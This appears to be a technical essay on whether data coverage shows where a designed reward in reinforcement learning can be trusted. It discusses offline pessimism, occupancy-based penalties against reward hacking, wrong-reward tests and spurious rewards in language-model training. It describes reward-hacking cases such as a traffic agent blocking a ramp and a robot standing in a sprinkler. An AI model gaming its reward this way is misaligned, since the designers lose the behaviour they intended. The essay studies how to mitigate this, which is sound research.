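# Whether Data Support Shows Where a Designed Reward Can Be Trusted

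## Designed rewards and the rule of trusting them only where there are data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring what it does. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Sometimes a model learns the reward function from human judgements, but often people write it themselves or have a model write it. A reward function written either way is called a *designed reward* or *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the function that would score behaviour as the designer wants, which nobody observes in full.

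A designed reward can differ from the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time, comfort and traffic law against one another, and that many such factors are hard to measure. A *misspecification* is a difference between the designed and the true reward that more samples would not remove. Training on a misspecified reward can lead to *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the designed reward and badly on the true one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives two well-known examples: a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat that loops in place for points instead of winning the race.

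Anyone who has to use a designed reward therefore needs to know where it can be trusted. Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record and cannot try anything new, handles a similar-looking problem by relying on estimates only where data support them. Theorems support this simple rule, but researchers developed it for a different kind of error, and how much of it applies to designed rewards depends on the details.

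### A world of six cells

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test their ideas in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The designer expects grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. A version with six cells and invented numbers is enough to define the terms. The top row holds the start, a middle cell and the target, and the bottom row is all dirt. The *state* is the cell where the robot stands, and an *action* is a move to a neighbouring cell. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, while the *dynamics* determine which state comes next. The *return* of a policy is its average total reward over a run. Usually a discount factor γ makes later steps count for a little less, but this hardly matters over runs of two or four moves, so every step here counts in full.

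On the designer's map, the middle cell is grass. The designed reward gives 10 for reaching the target, −1 for entering a dirt cell and −4 for entering grass. The direct route over the grass returns −4 + 10 = 6, and the detour along the bottom row returns −3 + 10 = 7, so the robot takes the detour, as the designer wanted. If the middle cell is lava instead, it contributes 0 because the formula has no term for lava. The direct route then returns 10, so the robot takes it. If the true reward for entering lava is −100, the true return of that route is −90.

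The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time, and it lets us say what "where there are data" means. A robot that always takes the detour spends a quarter of its moves on each of four state-action pairs. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two-move and four-move routes makes three moves on average and spends a sixth of them on each of six pairs. The (normalised) return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, so an error in the reward at a pair with zero occupancy does no harm, however large it is. The error starts to do harm when training shifts occupancy towards that pair. An error that makes the reward too high encourages that shift.

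### Why a fixed record misleads

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, without interacting with its environment. Each record describes one transition: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Some other policy produced the data, which in medicine might be doctors' treatment decisions.

To beat the recorded behaviour, the agent must depart from it somewhere. It must therefore answer "what if" questions about actions that appear rarely or never in the data, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The estimated values of these actions can be too high or too low, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours those that are too high. An offline agent cannot correct the estimate by trying the overrated action and getting a poor result, as an online agent would. In long tasks the error also spreads, because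 the value of each state is estimated from the values of the states after it.

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and a set of options, called arms, that each give a random reward. The offline task is to identify the best arm from a list of past pulls. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while the others give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Almost all the pulls on the list are of the best arm, but one worse arm was pulled once and happened to give 1. Its average is therefore 1, so choosing the arm with the highest average selects it. They also prove that, however long the list, from 500 pulls up, there is a bandit whose best arm supplies over nine tenths of the data, but where choosing the highest average gives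 an expected reward close to 0.3 below the best arm's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Estimation error averages out to zero for an arm fixed in advance, but not for an arm chosen for its high estimate, because the lucky draws that inflate an arm's estimate also make it more likely to be chosen. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this mechanism spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

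### Pessimism

The remedy is to score options lower the less data there are about them. Rashidinejad and colleagues replace the average reward of arm *a* by

average(*a*) − √( log(2|A| / δ) / (2N(*a*)) )

where N(*a*) is the number of pulls of that arm, |A| the number of arms and δ the chance of error one accepts. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.73 for an arm with one pull and 0.08 for an arm with 450. The lucky arm drops to −0.73, the best arm only to 0.42, and the best arm wins. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a definite reason: the average of N independent draws typically lies within a distance of that order from the mean it estimates.

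Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, extends this subtraction to problems with several steps. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracts an uncertainty penalty Γ(s, a). If Γ bounds the estimation error with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, so gaps in the data elsewhere do not affect the bound.

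The overview *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as "staying within the current data distribution". The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the drawback that a pessimistic policy avoids thinly covered regions even where the true value is high. Online algorithms do the reverse and add a bonus for rarely tried actions, since trying them brings information.

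Counting works when there are few states. A walking robot with continuous joint angles hardly ever repeats a state exactly, so researchers fit a model of the dynamics to the record and ask where that model is reliable. The MOReL algorithm (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's predicted distribution over next states is guaranteed to be close to the real one. The algorithm then alters the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent never leaves and which gives a large negative reward at every step. Planning in the altered model produces a policy whose real return is, up to small error terms, at least as high as its return in the model.

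*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of setting a hard border. It trains the agent on r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where *u* estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A policy can therefore take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Because the penalty depends on estimated error rather than distance from the data, two equally unfamiliar states can receive different penalties. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *u* as typically the disagreement among several models trained on the same data, which reflects ignorance due to limited data. The original algorithm used the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicted, which also reflects randomness in the environment.

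### How much data is enough

Older guarantees asked the data to cover whatever any policy might do. Pessimism makes do with much less. Write d(s, a) for the occupancy of the best policy and μ(s, a) for the share of the data at that pair. The *single-policy coverage condition* is that some finite number C satisfies

d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state and action.

The data must include everything the best policy does, but they may omit anything else.

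Suppose the detour is the best policy in the six-cell world. If the data come from the coin-tossing robot, each pair on the detour has a ratio of 1/4 to 1/6, so C is 1.5. If the recorded robot took the detour in only one run out of a hundred, C rises to about 50. If it never did, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The first two cases have the same *support*, the set of pairs with more than zero probability, but different *coverage*, which is how densely the data represent the situations a policy will reach. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in problems of many steps, the shortfall scales as √(C/N) once C is clearly above 1. The second data set would therefore need about 34 times as many samples for the same guarantee, despite having the same support.

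The condition can also be met when the rest of the data show bad behaviour. A record full of crashes is sufficient if it contains the best policy's path often enough and the recorded rewards are true.

### The same rule for a designed reward

The proposal is to subtract from the designed reward a penalty that grows as the data become sparser. Another version, modeled on MOReL, keeps the designed reward inside the region the data cover and replaces it with a large negative number outside. Both work in the six-cell world. The designer's map has no lava, but the count for lava is zero, so a large enough penalty sends the robot back to the detour.

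*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives experimental support for pessimism combined with well-chosen data. Li and colleagues trained offline agents on recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Many of the resulting policies did better than the policy that had produced the recordings. In a gridworld with a key to reach and lava to avoid, all three kinds of wrong reward led to the same successful policy, under a penalty of order 1/√n, where n is the number of times a state-action pair occurs in the data. This happened because recorded runs that touched lava had stopped early while runs that reached the key went on, so a policy that stays within the data for as long as possible ends up at the key. Li and colleagues warn that data with the opposite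 bias would do harm even under a correct reward. The result gives no ground for trusting the reward in the region the data cover, since the reward there was wrong by construction.

The first difficulty with the proposal is that a written formula comes with no data set. In the bandit, N(*a*) belongs in the penalty because the estimate is an average of N(*a*) draws. A formula gives 0 for lava every time, so there is no scatter for repetition to reduce. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the reward function of the task one wants to solve, and rewards computed from a misspecified formula violate that assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise distinguish offline learning, where the problem is missing coverage, from their own subject, where the reward is wrong. They leave open whether offline algorithms could prevent reward hacking.

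So the count needs a new meaning, and the literature suggests several things that one might count. One is the set of environments in which the designer tested the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designed reward as evidence about the true one, to be read against those environments. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the designer's having written one of them is no evidence against the other. (Inverse reward design, their method, turns this into a probability distribution over true rewards.)

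A second candidate is the behaviour of a *base policy*, a reference policy whose visited states and actions count as covered. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and write a reward that suits it. Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive as they normally do. They therefore require the designed and true rewards to correlate over the state-action pairs the base policy visits, and allow any disagreement at pairs it never reaches. From this they derive a bound that involves the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

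Some designed rewards depend on a trained classifier, which does have a data set. In the fuller version of the Lavaland example, the designer trains a terrain classifier and writes the reward in terms of its output. On lava, that output is arbitrary. One can count the classifier's training images, but the count bears only on whether it recognises grass. Even thousands of images of grass are no evidence that −4 is the right reward for driving over it.

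These stand-ins need not agree, even in six cells. A robot that follows the designed reward on the designer's map takes the detour and never enters the grass, so with that robot as base policy the grass is uncovered. Yet the map contained grass, the designer set a price on it, and the classifier saw plenty of it. Whoever asks whether a reward is covered has to say by what. (For a language model, whose longer outputs almost never recur, even the counting is in doubt.)

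### Three questions in one

Asking whether a situation is covered also combines three questions: whether anyone knows what will happen there, whether anyone has checked the reward there, and whether the reward is right. Offline theory mostly addresses the first. In MOReL, "known" refers to the accuracy of the dynamics model, and Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is given, as does the theory behind MOPO. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and sets up the offline problem with records that contain no rewards, since the learner already has the reward function. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) deals with records in which only some transitions have a reward label. Its offline error term depends only on the transitions, so labelling more of them doesn't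 change it.

Suppose an earlier robot drove through the lava a thousand times, ruining its tyres but always arriving. The dynamics of that cell are now well known, so MOReL would leave the designed reward of 0 unchanged, and a count-based penalty would shrink to almost nothing. More data would therefore make either method more likely to choose the wrong route. Inspecting those runs and looking at the tyres would be a check of the reward, but transition counts do not record whether anyone has done this. Such a check can also miss the problem, as it would if the designer looked only at arrival times.

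A designed reward can also be right where there are no data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run and rescored them with a reward for jumping. That reward was right by stipulation, because it defined the task, but good jumps lay outside the recorded data. MOPO, a model-based learner with a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, reached an average return of 4,017, against 1,809 for the best run in the recordings and 1,070 for the best of the methods that held the policy close to recorded behaviour. Without the penalty, the same learner reached 2,971. Caution about the dynamics helped here, but refusing to apply the reward outside the data would have ruled out the jump.

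Coverage and correctness thus vary independently. Trusting a reward exactly where there are data is right in the top left and bottom right cells of the following table. In the top right, it means trusting an incorrect reward, and in the bottom left, it means distrusting a correct one.

| | Designed reward correct | Designed reward wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Grass and dirt in Lavaland, on the map the designer used | Hopper recordings with the sign of every reward reversed |
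| **Uncovered** | Jumping, for a cheetah with recordings only of running | Lava, which the designer's map did not contain |

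## Keeping a policy near covered behaviour and what that guarantees

The strongest version of the rule uses a base policy instead of a count of data. The designer picks this policy, measures how closely the designed reward follows the true one in the situations the policy reaches, and penalises the agent for moving away from those situations. A theorem then bounds how far the true return can fall. The designer can also train on deliberately wrong rewards to find out whether good behaviour came from the reward or from the data.

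### Choosing a base policy and estimating the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy both to determine where the designed reward has to make sense and to judge the result. They count behaviour as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy, so a poor base policy is easy to beat. They trained the base policy for a traffic simulator to imitate a standard model of human driving. The one for an insulin pump imitated a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and the one for pandemic restrictions imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used.

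Laidlaw and colleagues compare the designed reward with the true reward using the ordinary correlation coefficient r, weighting each state-action pair by how often the base policy visits it. If r = 1, the two rewards are equal on the pairs the base policy visits, apart from scale and a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that r be positive.

That is a weak requirement. In one example, the middle cell of the six-cell world contains lava and the base policy chooses between the two routes by tossing a coin. The designed reward for moving into the lava is 0 and the true reward is −100, but the two rewards agree on the other five pairs. Their correlation is 0.37, so the designed reward meets the requirement even though it doesn't penalise entering the lava.

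Estimating r takes some knowledge of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) suggests getting true-reward labels for a sample of the pairs the base policy visits. The designer computes the sample correlation and uses the standard Fisher z-transformation to put a confidence interval around it. With 100 labelled pairs and a sample correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93.

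That interval is optimistic because the formula assumes independent and roughly normal draws. Successive steps of a run resemble each other, and a reward with rare disasters is far from normal. A sample of 100 also has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a region that holds 1% of the base policy's behaviour.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let D be the gain in designed reward over the base policy and T the gain in true reward. Each is a difference in average reward per step, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues is

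T ≥ (1/r) · ( D − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved. If d(s, a) is the new policy's occupancy and μ(s, a) the base policy's, then

χ² = the average of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) − 1 over the pairs the new policy visits.

It is zero when both policies visit every pair equally often. The single-policy coverage condition limits the largest value of the ratio d/μ, whereas the theorem uses its average. If the new policy visits a pair that the base policy never visits, the ratio is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

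The factor √(1 − r²), which scales the penalty for moving the policy, is 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.95 at r = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker correlation does not bring a larger gain, even though the bound divides by r, because D can never exceed √χ². The best bound obtainable from a given shift is therefore (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That multiplier is 0.63 at r = 0.9 and 0.15 at r = 0.3.

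The proof is short. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them Z̃ (designed) and Z (true). Their mismatch is M = Z̃ − rZ. Under the base policy M has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy its average is D − rT. Because M averages 0 under the base policy, that average can also be written as

D − rT = Σ ( d − μ ) · M = Σ [ √μ · M ] · [ ( d − μ ) / √μ ]

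The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first bracket add up to the variance of M, which is 1 − r², and those of the second add up to χ². So D − rT is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. The correlation limits the size of the mismatch on base behaviour, and the divergence limits how far the new policy can concentrate where that mismatch is worst.

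A numerical example shows how quickly the guarantee runs out. Suppose r = 0.9 and the new policy raises the designed reward by 2 standard deviations. It moves entirely into a region that holds a share p of the base policy's behaviour, and visits the pairs there in the same proportions as the base policy does. Then d/μ is 1/p throughout that region, and χ² is 1/p − 1.

If the region holds a fifth of base behaviour (p = 1/5), χ² is 4 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of (2 − √0.76)/0.9, or about 1.25 standard deviations. If p = 1/100, χ² is 99 and the same formula gives −2.6, so improvement is no longer guaranteed and the true return may drop substantially. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when χ² reaches about 21, where the region holds about 4.5% of base behaviour.

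The policy that moved into the 1% region stayed within the data's support, so a rule that checks only whether data exist would have counted the reward as trustworthy there. Even if the designed and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the designed reward in such a region could be 2 standard deviations above average while the true reward is almost 2.5 below, because the other 99% of behaviour dominates the correlation.

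### Turning the bound into a penalty

Since the designer cannot maximise T directly, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the part of the bound that the designer can compute:

designed return − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the designed reward under the base policy. A policy identical to the base policy has no gain and no penalty. Whatever policy maximises the expression therefore has a bound of at least zero, so its true return is no lower than the base policy's.

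The guarantee goes no further than that. For every r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a small problem in which some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. But if the base policy is already close to optimal, the maximiser will be too.

The coin-tossing robot can meet the guarantee of "no lower than the base policy's" and still drive into lava in half of its runs, because the penalised optimum is to keep tossing the coin. Always driving over the lava would raise its average designed reward per move from 2.8 to 5, but the penalty outweighs the gain. Always taking the detour would lower the designed average. If the base policy had always taken the detour, r would have been 1 and the penalty zero, and the requirement to stay in the support would have kept the robot off the lava.

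Training of language models on human preferences commonly uses a different penalty. It compares the probabilities of actions in each state and leaves out how often the policy reaches the state. Small differences in action can add up. Suppose that the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving a good state for good, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The action probabilities hardly differ, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the good state falls by a third. Laidlaw and colleagues build on this to prove that no penalty of a broad class on action probabilities can guarantee against reward hacking. (For a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty coincide.)

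They also replace the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of d/μ, with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. When a policy moves from a region containing a fifth of base behaviour to one containing a hundredth, the KL divergence rises from 1.6 to 4.6, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 4 to 99.

Realistic simulators have too many states to list the occupancy of each, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio d/μ. They train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the current policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. An optimal discriminator outputs the logarithm of d/μ. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy using the designed reward minus the estimated penalty.

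For stability, the implementation caps the penalty on any single step and drops the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the cap, training broke down with numerical errors. But the largest ratios occur where the base policy hardly ever goes, so the cap puts only a finite penalty on behaviour that should be forbidden.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in environments where they could compute the true reward and hide it from the agent. In the traffic simulator, the designed reward is average speed, while the true reward penalises commuting time. An agent trained on speed alone parks a car on the motorway ramp, which keeps the main road clear but leaves the cars behind it waiting for ever. In the pandemic simulator, the designed reward leaves out the political backlash against restrictions. In the insulin simulator, it prioritises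 reducing the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, the robot also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

The remaining environment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human preferences scores a language model's answers. A small reward model served as the designed reward and a much larger one as the true reward, so neither was written by hand.

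The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the chi-squared divergence and the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
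| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent performed worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty, and better when trained with the occupancy penalty. In traffic and insulin control, the penalised agent closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it closed 11%. Penalising only the states visited, using KL divergence, did better there, with a score of −10.24, but still missed most of the possible improvement.

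The tomato result makes the method look slightly better than it is. For the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues used an agent trained on the true reward and added a 10% chance of a random action. A designer who lacks the true reward would not have such a base policy.

A more serious reservation is that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the "best penalty strength" by looking at the true reward. The choice matters because, in traffic, cutting the best strength to a quarter lowered the median from −1.15 to −54.35 thousand.

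According to the theorem, setting λ equal to σ is strict enough for any positive correlation, so a policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective should never do worse than the base policy. At that setting, the agents beat the base policy clearly in traffic and the gridworld, and narrowly in the pandemic simulator. In insulin control, the median was −113.3 thousand, far below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. The theorem rules this out for an exact maximiser, so the problem probably lies in the optimisation or the estimated divergence.

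### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same correlation but treat the true reward as an opponent's choice. The opponent may pick any reward that has correlation r with the designed one on base behaviour, and the agent looks for the policy whose return is highest against the worst pick. They solve the opponent's problem exactly and obtain

T ≥ r · D − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − D² )

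Any permitted true reward consists of r times the designed reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The opponent chooses the remainder to penalise the agent's shift in behaviour. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with the designed reward, it cannot penalise the part of the shift that produces the designed gain, D, so the formula subtracts that part from χ².

In the earlier example with r = 0.9, D = 2 and χ² = 4, D² equals χ², so no divergence is left for the opponent to use, and the guaranteed true gain is 1.8 standard deviations instead of 1.25. With χ² = 99, the bound is −2.45 instead of −2.6. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, D²/(1 − r²), so the newer analysis does not enlarge the set of shifts that are certain to do no harm. It does give a more accurate bound for each shift, which can change which policy ranks best.

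Liu and colleagues also examined the discriminator. The original ORPO code updated it only a few times per round, and the resulting policies still visited pairs that the base policy never visited. In the tomato gridworld, more updates reduced the share of such visits from 2.5 to 0.3 per 10,000, and the share was 0.1 per 10,000 with their own max-min method. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the discriminator flagged no such visits for any policy, but they suspect that it may have missed rare events.

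On the true reward, the max-min policy clearly beat ORPO in the pandemic simulator (−11.01 against −12.84, with the base policy at −12.01) and slightly beat it in insulin control, but did worse in traffic, the gridworld and RLHF. Its advantage was mainly in worst-case return, the quantity it maximises.

Their search over r is the most useful part for anyone applying the method. They trained a max-min policy for each r from 0.1 to 0.9 in four environments, and 23 of those 36 policies earned less true reward than the base policy. In traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 beat the base policy. Both strict and lenient settings failed, which again suggests that the training fell short of the theory.

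Liu and colleagues selected r without using the true reward, by choosing the value with the best worst-case return, and the resulting policy beat the base policy in all five environments. This result supports the procedure, but it depends on training details the theorem leaves out. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues reported true rewards of 8.6 and 8.0 at penalty strengths of 0.025 and 0.05. But when Liu and colleagues ran ORPO at nine strengths from 0.021 to 0.05, no true reward exceeded 0.84.

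### Whether the data or the reward did the work

The hopper trained on deliberately wrong rewards showed that restricting an agent to covered behaviour may be enough by itself to produce good performance. So when an agent stays near covered behaviour and performs well, the designed reward may not be the reason.

Li and colleagues explain how this happens in offline learning. A pessimistic learner has to reckon with every reward that agrees with the record on the recorded pairs, including rewards that are terrible everywhere else. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm therefore comes close to solving a constrained problem:

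maximise the return under the recorded reward, while never visiting a pair where μ(s, a) = 0

The resulting tendency to stay inside the data over the long run has been called a "survival instinct". The pessimistic learner plans ahead to avoid states where the record breaks off, for example because an operator stopped the run. An agent that merely copies recorded actions can still end up in those states.

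Under this constraint, the recorded reward only determines which policy is chosen from those that can stay inside the data. If all of those policies are good, any recorded reward will lead to a good one. Li and colleagues formalise this by considering the solutions to the constrained problem for every reward in a class of possible recorded rewards. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for that class if even the worst solution has a true return within ε of the best achievable. (The full definition also allows for approximate solutions.) Data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias, since the only way to stay inside them is to do what that policy did.

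So an offline learner has two ways to succeed: the recorded reward is correct, or the data are positively biased. Good performance alone does not reveal which of them applied. Li and colleagues therefore turn their three wrong rewards (zero, random and negated) into a test and estimate

positive bias = J* / max( J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0 )

where J* is an estimate of the best achievable true return and the other terms are the true returns of the three wrongly trained policies. If J* is 100 and the worst of the three earns 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst earns 20, it is 1.25. If all three reach 100, it is infinite.

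Of the negated, zero and random rewards, the negated reward is the most demanding, because an exact learner given the negated true reward would find the worst policy that can stay inside the data. A designer who has no formula for the true reward can negate the designed one, and zero and random rewards require no knowledge of the true reward. Someone still has to judge how well the resulting policies behave, because the estimate compares true returns.

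Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on 30 data sets for walking robots and robot arms, plus a smaller set of safety tasks. The clearest successes were with the hopper, a robot that has to move forward without falling. In recordings of a moderately good policy, the average run lasted 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. ATAC, an algorithm with provable pessimism, kept the hopper upright for more than 997 steps on average under each of the three wrong rewards, and for 808 under the true one. A run in these recordings ended when the robot fell, so longer runs scored higher, almost in proportion to their length.

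Part of the difference between the wrong rewards and the true one comes from how the data were prepared. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls, so that falling would count as leaving the data. On recordings of random hopper behaviour, ATAC lasted 959 steps with the negated reward and 79 with the true one. With the falls removed for the true reward too, it lasted 567 steps. The algorithm also matters. Under wrong rewards, CQL, another popular offline method, failed almost completely on every data set for a two-legged walker except the expert one.

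The halfcheetah, a running robot, gave the opposite result. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying inside the data does not separate good running from bad. Except on expert recordings, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behaviour. On a mixture of moderate and expert runs, whose scores ranged from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell as the recorded reward moved further from the true one.

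Training with wrong rewards also gave worse results on the "medium-replay" recordings of the hopper and the walker, which came from many different policies. PSPI, the other provably pessimistic algorithm in the study, still kept the hopper upright for the full 1,000 steps when trained on these recordings with zero or negated rewards. But the recordings contain many ways of staying upright, few of which may be good for moving forward, so the learner needed a correct reward to choose among them.

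Labelling choices can create the bias. For 15 tasks with a robot arm, Li and colleagues marked successful runs as finished, which in effect lets them continue for ever, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. With those labels, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat plain imitation, even under wrong rewards. Without the labels, successful and failed runs would have had the same length, and the data would generally not have had this bias.

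### Why more data can make a wrong reward more dangerous

Wider coverage usually helps offline learning because the data are more likely to contain what the best policy does. But if the reward is wrong, it also gives the agent more ways to behave badly. Any policy that stays within the narrower data also stays within the wider data, so widening the data can make the worst available policy worse but not better.

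The recorded runs across the lava in the six-cell world were an example of this. If the record contains only the detour, a pessimistic robot will take the detour, whatever the designed reward for lava is. The designed reward can lead the robot across the lava only if the record also contains enough runs across it.

The method of Laidlaw and colleagues has a partial safeguard. If the base policy also crosses the lava and the labelled sample includes those crossings, the correlation reflects the error there. Before adding exploratory data, a designer can run the wrong-reward test on both the old and the new data. If wrong rewards lead to good behaviour on the old, narrow data but not on the new data, the outcome now depends on the designed reward, and a check that happened to pass on the old data is no reason to trust that reward.

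Designers can also put their knowledge into the data instead of the reward, by selecting which data to keep. On a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety cost and then ran ordinary offline algorithms. The results were broadly comparable to those of the best specialised safe-learning methods, although the agents still incurred high safety costs on tasks that involved moving in a circle. This approach still requires someone who can recognise an unsafe transition.

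### Random rewards in language-model training

A similar puzzle arose in 2025 with language models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, so its reward is designed. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program's verdict with random rewards. The synthesis *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

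Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that clipping, which limits how much a single training update can change the model's probabilities, can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. The second is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Others attribute the gains to the model's strength, arguing that clipping's effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

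*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the suspicion of leakage with newly generated calculation problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and brought marginal gains at most, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likens training on random rewards with clipping to training that only makes a model's choices less random. It also argues that its training problems were not among the model's known data sources, but the concern about MATH-500 remains because the leak affects the test. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

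In both offline learning and the Qwen experiments, training on a reward that carried no information showed that an improvement credited to the reward could have another source. For the hopper, that source could be the selection of recorded runs, and for Qwen, it could be what the model had learned in earlier training. Both effects depended on the particular data or model and did not appear elsewhere.

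The hopper agent learned from a fixed record, and pessimism kept it near the behaviour that record covered. A language model in this kind of training writes new answers and receives rewards for them, so no fixed record limits its behaviour. The hopper stayed upright for nearly every step under the negated reward, but the inverted reward ruined the language model's performance on new problems. Li and colleagues' theorem therefore does not guarantee that a language model will perform well when trained on a wrong reward. A designer can still use their control by training once on random rewards and comparing the results on problems written after the model's training data were collected.

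## Defining coverage for text and for agents

Applying a count-based penalty requires checking whether a new situation is among the recorded ones. This is easy in a world of six cells, because the robot keeps returning to the same cells. But a language model mostly writes texts that nobody has written before, and an agent working on a computer produces a history that no other run will match. Researchers therefore use computable substitutes for support, which often differ in what they count as covered.

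### Strict support and observed data

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible strings of 100 tokens. The model's support for a given prompt is the set of strings to which it gives more than zero probability. The model's last stage, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities and never gives a token exactly zero, so every finite string the generation rules permit has positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*. Someone who trusted the reward everywhere in the support would therefore trust it on all 10^500 strings, including any that exploit an error in the reward.

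At the opposite extreme, counting only the observed strings as covered leaves almost every possible string uncovered. A trillion samples contain at most 10^12 different strings, or 10^-488 of the possible ones. Comparing only the beginnings of strings helps a little. If each position has ten plausible next tokens, a trillion samples could at best include every plausible 12-token beginning once.

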